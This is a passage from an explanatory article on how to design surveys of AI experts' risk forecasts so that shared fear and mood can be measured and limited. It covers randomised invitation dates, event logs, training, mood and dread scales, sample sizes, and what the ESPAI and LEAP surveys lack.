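Only 60% say yes, while 40% say no, more than the predicted 24%. The rule therefore picks "no", which is correct, even though most people said yes.

MIT reports that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence. The tests covered US state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks at auction. None of them involved forecasting a catastrophe. The rule also chooses between answers instead of producing a probability, so an AI survey could ask panellists whether the risk of extinction is above 5% and what share of the panel will say it is. The second question would need careful wording, since at least one LEAP panellist mistook a question about his colleagues' votes for one about his own probability.

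The "surprisingly popular" rule could help if a few experts know something important and realise that their colleagues don't. It would fail if the experts' answers reflected fear instead of knowledge. Suppose a frightening incident leads 60% of a panel to say that the risk is above 5%, although the evidence supports 2%. If everyone realises how worried the others are and predicts that 60% will give that answer, neither answer is surprisingly popular and the rule can't choose between them. If many experts hide their worry at work, so that the panel predicts only 45%, the rule will pick "above 5%" because more experts gave that answer than the panel predicted. The rule's assumptions about how people answer would no longer hold, but the survey data would look the same as when a minority is well informed.

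## How should a survey be built to limit and measure the distortion?

No pooling rule can remove the effect of a feeling that most respondents share, so organisers have to plan for it before they send the first invitation. The table sets out a design for a panel of several hundred AI experts who estimate dates and risks. Nobody appears to have tried the whole design. "Tested elsewhere" means researchers have tried the step on other professionals, the public or laboratory volunteers. "Only reasoned" means the step follows from the error model, but nobody appears to have tried it for this purpose. The grades describe how much evidence exists, and that evidence isn't always favourable.

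| Step | Error it targets | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Define the outcomes and randomise the wording | Shared and personal bias | Tested with AI experts |
| Recruit from a fixed list and record refusals | Shared bias from who answers | Partly tested with AI experts |
| Invite people on random dates | Shared bias from news and moods | Tested elsewhere |
| Log major events | Shared bias from news and moods | Only reasoned |
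| Train briefly, then present base rates and evidence for both sides | Personal bias and occasion noise | Tested elsewhere |
| Take a private first estimate, with reasons and a mood scale | Personal bias and occasion noise | Reasons tested elsewhere, mood scale only reasoned |
| Discuss | Personal bias | Tested with AI experts, who changed their answers little |
| Take a private second estimate | Shared bias from group pressure | Tested elsewhere |
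| Repeat weeks later | Occasion noise | Tested elsewhere |
| Publish results by date and format | Shared bias | Only reasoned |

### Before anyone answers

Experts' disagreement about a probability is useful only if they have the same event in mind. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's organisers dropped a question about the use of AI in school lessons because so many people misread it. According to Grace, ESPAI's organisers look for such problems in advance by asking test respondents to think aloud as they answer. Different clear wordings of the same question can still produce very different numbers, so organisers should randomly assign respondents to different versions. They should also ask about a hazard unrelated to AI, such as an asteroid strike, to detect a general rise in fear.

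People who don't take part may have different reasons. Dietterich declined ESPAI because he objected to its framing. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. Of these two reasons, only Dietterich's has much to do with opinions of AI risk. Organisers should therefore count explicit refusals, unanswered invitations and abandoned questionnaires separately, and ask people who refuse for a one-line reason. Grace knows of a few researchers who avoided ESPAI because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested such people might be 10% of non-respondents, which she thinks unlikely.

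ESPAI's organisers also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but women responded at 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. People with a first degree from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher estimates of risk. Organisers can reweight the answers to correct for these differences, but not for differences in fear between otherwise similar researchers. A better check would be to offer a random sample of the people who didn't reply a larger payment to answer a single question. Survey statisticians have used such follow-ups since the 1940s.

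A panel survey should report two response rates, one among current panel members and one that also counts people who refused to join or left. Most members can answer every survey even when the panel represents only the few people who were willing to join. In Pew Research Center's *Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 91% of the panel members asked to take one survey of the US public did so, but the rate was 3% after counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or had left it. LEAP's recruitment lists contained 4,013 names, and 280 of those people, or about 7%, completed at least one survey. Referrals and other additions presumably account for the rest of LEAP's 339 experts.

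Respondents should be able to give an unpopular estimate without their colleagues finding out. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) surveyed 568 political scientists about American democracy and used an outside firm to manage the invitations so that the experts stayed anonymous. Such a firm could also hold the codes that link each person's answers across survey waves.

### Random dates and an event log

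Inviting experts on random dates makes it fairer to compare answers from before and after an event, because people who reply late may differ from those who reply early. The 1988 Canadian Election Study released a new random sample of voters for interview each day, which let its researchers trace how opinion moved after a televised leaders' debate. AI survey organisers could do the same over several weeks and compare people by invitation date rather than reply date, since only the invitation date is random. They should also check whether an alarming event changed the response rate, since frightened people might be keener to answer.

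The event log should be a dated list of model releases, security incidents, prominent resignations and government orders, written by someone who can't see the answers. The organisers should set the criteria for inclusion in advance and include non-AI events, such as wars and market crashes, that might affect many respondents' moods. Without a log, an analyst could search the results for a jump and then find a news story to explain it. If an analyst made twenty unrelated comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance of at least one.

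### Training and base rates

Brief training in forecasting is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested repeatedly in randomised trials. In each of its four annual tournaments, the Good Judgment Project gave a random group of volunteers less than an hour of instruction. They learned to start from how often similar events had happened, update in proportion to the evidence, average independent estimates and watch for common biases. Their Brier scores were 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than those of untrained volunteers in the successive years.

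Each of these comparisons involved about 200 to 400 people and left out anyone who had forecast 30 questions or fewer, so dropouts may have affected the results. In the first year, a different course, which taught people to think through scenarios, improved scores by 11%, so the exact content may matter less than getting people to think methodically. Forecasters who said they had used a comparison class (a set of similar past events) were more accurate than those who relied on political principles, but they chose their own methods, so this doesn't show that comparison classes made them more accurate.

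In a 2021 analysis of the same tournaments, Satopää and colleagues concluded that training reduced noise more than bias. This suggests that training would reduce occasion noise in AI surveys more than it would reduce the effect of shared dread. However, the volunteers forecast political and economic events, most of which had outcomes within months, and no published trial appears to have tested such training on AI researchers. Karger and colleagues proposed preparing people for questions about extinction by having them practice estimating probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. That could teach experts to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, but it would not help them judge which probability applies to AI.

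Base rates give experts a starting point other than their feelings. Jackson and colleagues say that experts struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on. But if the organisers' figure is wrong, everyone who uses it will make the same mistake. LEAP told panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours, and the source later revised its estimate to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, nine times the figure shown but only 4.4 times the revised midpoint.

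Rosenberg and colleagues found that worried and sceptical experts disagree even about which base rate to use for an AI catastrophe. Organisers could ask one person from each side to write a one-page briefing, both the same length, let each check the other's facts, and randomise which briefing respondents read first. If the order changes the answers, the briefings are influencing the estimates.

### Measuring mood and dread

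Four ratings from 1 to 9 would be enough to measure respondents' current mood: how pleasant it is, and how afraid, how angry and how much in control they feel. Fear, anger and a sense of control need separate ratings because each affected laboratory volunteers' estimates differently. The standard mood questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, asks people to rate 20 words such as "nervous" and "enthusiastic", which is too long for a busy researcher and still doesn't cover everything an AI survey needs.

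The survey should measure dread on a separate scale, with questions such as how much fear respondents feel when they picture the catastrophe and how calmly they can think about it. The scale should cover only feelings, not whether the catastrophe would be uncontrollable or fatal.

The mood ratings should come at the start, before any mention of catastrophe, or they will partly measure a reaction to the survey. The dread ratings should come after the last probability question in the session, because a respondent who has just described her fear may let it influence her next answer. In a wave with a discussion, that means after the second estimate.

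Even a neutral mood question can change what it measures. Karim Kassam and Wendy Mendes found in 2013 that asking volunteers to rate their emotions changed their cardiovascular reactions when an experimenter had provoked anger, but not shame. Organisers can check whether a mood scale has a similar effect on probabilities by giving it to a random half of the panel at the start and to the rest at the end, then comparing the two groups' probabilities. The ratings taken at the end will be less useful as a measure of mood.

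A high estimate can also cause dread, so organisers will learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly than by comparing people once. If an expert's general anxiety rises during a quiet month for AI and her estimate rises too, the anxiety is a plausible cause. Small effects will be hard to detect, since finding a correlation of 0.1 takes about 780 people. Some respondents will be unaware of their mood or unwilling to report it.

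### Naming an irrelevant cause

Organisers could also try to weaken the effect of mood by pointing out its cause, as the interviewer did by asking students about the weather. Before the probability questions, they could tell respondents in a short note that poor sleep, illness or unrelated news can make everything look riskier, and ask whether any of these applies today.

The weather experiment is shaky support because it has not replicated well. Jeremy Yip and Stéphane Côté reported better evidence in 2013. They made volunteers anxious about something unrelated to the decision they faced, which reduced risk-taking among those who were poor at understanding emotions. Telling the volunteers why they felt anxious removed the difference between this group and those who understood emotions well. However, the experiment measured the volunteers' choices rather than their probability estimates.

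People can also overcorrect. Duane Wegener and Richard Petty showed in the 1990s that people who try to remove a bias rely on their own theory of how it works. An expert who believes a bad night made her too gloomy may lower her risk estimate even if the night had no effect. The note also can't help with dread of AI, because the cause of that dread is relevant to the survey's questions.

The organisers should therefore show the note to a random half of the respondents. If respondents' moods differ, the note may weaken the link between mood and answers without changing the average answer. To detect that the note had removed a correlation of 0.1 between mood and answers, the organisers would need about 1,560 people in each group. The note is more likely to have a visible effect on the average answer during a war or pandemic that has lowered most respondents' moods.

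### Accountability for reasons

Dietterich complained that ESPAI doesn't ask researchers to back up their predictions. LEAP asks its experts to explain theirs, and the explanations average 92 words. Human judges and language models decide which explanations win prizes, and the organisers keep the criteria secret so that experts can't tailor their explanations to fit.

In the most relevant experiment on accountability, Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock (1998) showed volunteers a film clip of bullying, then asked them to judge unrelated cases of negligence. Angrier volunteers wanted harsher punishments, unless they expected to justify their judgments to someone afterwards. Volunteers who expected to do so were just as angry, but paid more attention to the facts of each case. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can feel an emotion and still keep it out of a judgment.

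Accountability can also make judgments worse. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they know before answering that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose opinion they don't know. People who know the audience's opinion tend to agree with it, and people who learn after answering that they must explain themselves mostly defend what they said. An AI safety researcher who has to justify her estimate to her own laboratory might therefore shift it toward her colleagues' opinion, so an anonymous reviewer from elsewhere would be a better audience.

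Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for their results, their reasoning, both or neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate, and those judged on results did better than those judged only on reasoning. An AI survey can judge experts on results for near-term questions, but only on reasoning for questions about catastrophes such as extinction.

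### Discussion and repeated answers

The discussion can follow the IDEA protocol, with a facilitator and small groups that mix worried and sceptical experts. The organisers should publish the average estimate from before and after the discussion. They could also have some panellists read the anonymous reasons without discussing them. If the readers and the discussion groups change their answers by the same amount, the arguments probably caused the change. If only the discussion groups become more alarmed, people may be becoming alarmed because others in their group are.

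The organisers should ask the same question again several weeks later, without showing respondents their previous answers. They can then average the two answers. In a 2008 experiment by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, 428 people answered factual questions, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, and were then asked without warning to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging in a person's own second guess helped about a tenth as much as averaging in another person's guess when the second guess came immediately, and about a third as much when it came three weeks later.

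Averaging two answers from each expert would improve the result of a large AI survey very little. Suppose again that personal bias has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds and occasion noise one of 0.5. The typical error is then √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12, for a single answer and √(1 + 0.125), or 1.06, for the average of two. Averaging reduces the error by only about 5% because both answers contain the same personal bias.

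Repeating a question is more valuable as a way to measure occasion noise. If nothing important has happened between the two dates and the changes in people's answers have a standard deviation of 0.71, the standard deviation of occasion noise is 0.71/√2, or about 0.5. Nobody yet knows the real figure for AI experts. LEAP's repeated question can't supply it, because much of the change in answers over nine months reflects real news. If the gap is too short or the number too memorable, an expert who remembers saying 5% may say it again, which would make the noise look smaller than it is.

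### How many people?

The number of respondents determines whether organisers can detect a distortion at all. Suppose they want to detect a shift of 0.3 in log-odds, enough to turn 5% into 6.6% or 2% into 2.7%, by comparing people invited before and after an event. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/0.3²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of whatever the organisers compare.

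In a one-off survey, they compare answers from different people. The gap between ESPAI's mean and median suggested a standard deviation of about 2.4, so 2.5 is a reasonable assumption, and it gives about 1,090 people per group. (The earlier estimates for before-and-after comparisons assumed 1.1, which now looks optimistic.)

In a repeated panel, the organisers can compare changes in each person's answer instead. If occasion noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of the two answers, it adds 0.5 to the variance of the changes. If people's real changes of opinion have a standard deviation of about 0.7, they add another 0.5. The total variance is then 1.0, so the standard deviation is also 1.0, and each group needs about 175 people. If everyone answered twice within each wave and the organisers averaged each pair of answers, about 130 per group would be enough.

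These numbers are for an event that divides the respondents equally. If it happens after nine-tenths of them have been invited, the panel needs about 970 people instead of 350, and the one-off survey about 6,060 instead of 2,180. The organisers can't choose when news breaks, so they should recruit well above the minimum. They should also allow for dropouts. The number of LEAP experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, though by only 4% between the second and third. A panel that loses 23% of its members must start with about 455 to keep 350.

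### Burden and fatigue

The full design takes a lot of time from busy experts. LEAP pays about $167 for a survey that takes the median expert 44 minutes. At that rate, an extra hour of discussion for 350 experts would cost nearly $80,000 per wave. The organisers could instead invite a random 60 panellists to the discussion and compare them with 60 others. That would cost less than $14,000, but it could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.5 or more in log-odds. The mood and dread scales add much less time, perhaps a minute.

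Long-serving panellists may become bored, or practice may make them unlike the experts they are meant to represent. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* found that political scientists who had completed at least ten of Bright Line Watch's surveys were less pessimistic and more accurate than those who had completed one or two. Either practice helped, or the less accurate experts tended to leave. In the Good Judgment Project, taking part in a previous year didn't significantly improve accuracy, so departures are the more likely explanation, although the two groups had very different tasks. Organisers can check for such differences in their own panel by recruiting some new experts in every wave and comparing their answers with the veterans'.

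### Correcting away justified alarm

Organisers who measure dread may want to correct forecasts for it, and Bright Line Watch's record shows how a correction can help when outcomes are known. Little checked political scientists' forecasts of 69 bad events for American democracy. The experts gave the events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% happened. Those who rated American democracy lowest overestimated the most. Gloom could explain this pattern, but so could a well-reasoned, mistaken theory of politics.

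Little then adjusted the forecasts for this pessimism and took the median. Together, these steps halved the average squared error, from 0.20 to 0.10. He apparently tested the adjustment on the same events he had used to estimate it, so it would probably help less with new ones.

Simply lowering every alarming forecast would have been a mistake, because 13 of the 16 events to which the median expert gave more than a 75% chance happened. Little's adjustment therefore left the highest forecasts almost unchanged, but lowered one forecast of 50% to 14%.

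Such a correction can also go out of date. Bright Line Watch reports that by July 2026, 11 of the 37 threats to democracy that the forecasting site Metaculus was tracking for 2025 and 2026 had happened. The list differs from Little's, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a correction based on calmer years could easily be too strong for turbulent ones. Pessimistic forecasts also don't mean that experts misjudge the present. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) examined 19 waves of the same surveys for signs that bias explained experts' falling ratings of democracy, and found none.

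Organisers should publish the uncorrected answers as the main result. AI surveys have no resolved catastrophe forecasts from which to estimate a correction, and subtracting dread would also remove alarm that the evidence justifies. Organisers can show an adjusted figure beside the main result if they fixed the formula in advance and explain what evidence supports it.

The survey's organizers should also publish each respondent's anonymized answers, along with the week they were invited, the question format and the order of the briefing pages, so that others can look for distortions the organizers missed. ESPAI shows this is practical. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces Tom Adamczewski's new analysis of the survey, with open-source code that anyone can use on the data.

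### What ESPAI and LEAP lack

ESPAI is already large, randomises its wordings and compares respondents with non-respondents. Its main weakness is timing. According to AI Impacts, the main group received its invitations on 15 October 2023 and the survey closed on 24 October. If the organisers had spread the 18,459 working addresses randomly over ten weeks, they would have received about 278 responses a week. An event between the end of the fourth week and the end of the sixth would then have left at least 1,090 respondents on each side. The organisers would also have had to ask everyone the same risk question, because the largest group that answered a single version had only 1,321 people. A comparison of that group's two halves could reliably detect a rise from 5% only if it reached about 7.2%.

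ESPAI also has no briefing, discussion, second estimate or follow-up with the same people a few weeks later. Adding all of these would make the 15-minute survey so long that few researchers would complete it. But the organisers could ask a few hundred respondents one risk question again three weeks later, which would give the first direct measurement of occasion noise in AI experts' estimates of catastrophe.

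LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, collects their background data and written reasons, and awards prizes for accuracy. It doesn't appear to assign invitation dates at random within a wave, and its panellists answer without a structured discussion or a second estimate. By spring 2026 it had repeated only one question, which was about AI's importance rather than its danger. But most of the answers that the Forecasting Research Institute compared had changed very little, so the panel should be well suited to detecting small shifts.

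LEAP is slightly too small, however. If the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times were split into two equal groups, the smallest shift the organisers could reliably detect would be from 5% to about 6.9%, and using experts alone would make the groups smaller. LEAP could make the most progress with little extra effort by giving each panellist a random start date and repeating one question about catastrophe every few months. Neither project appears to have published measurements of its respondents' mood or dread.
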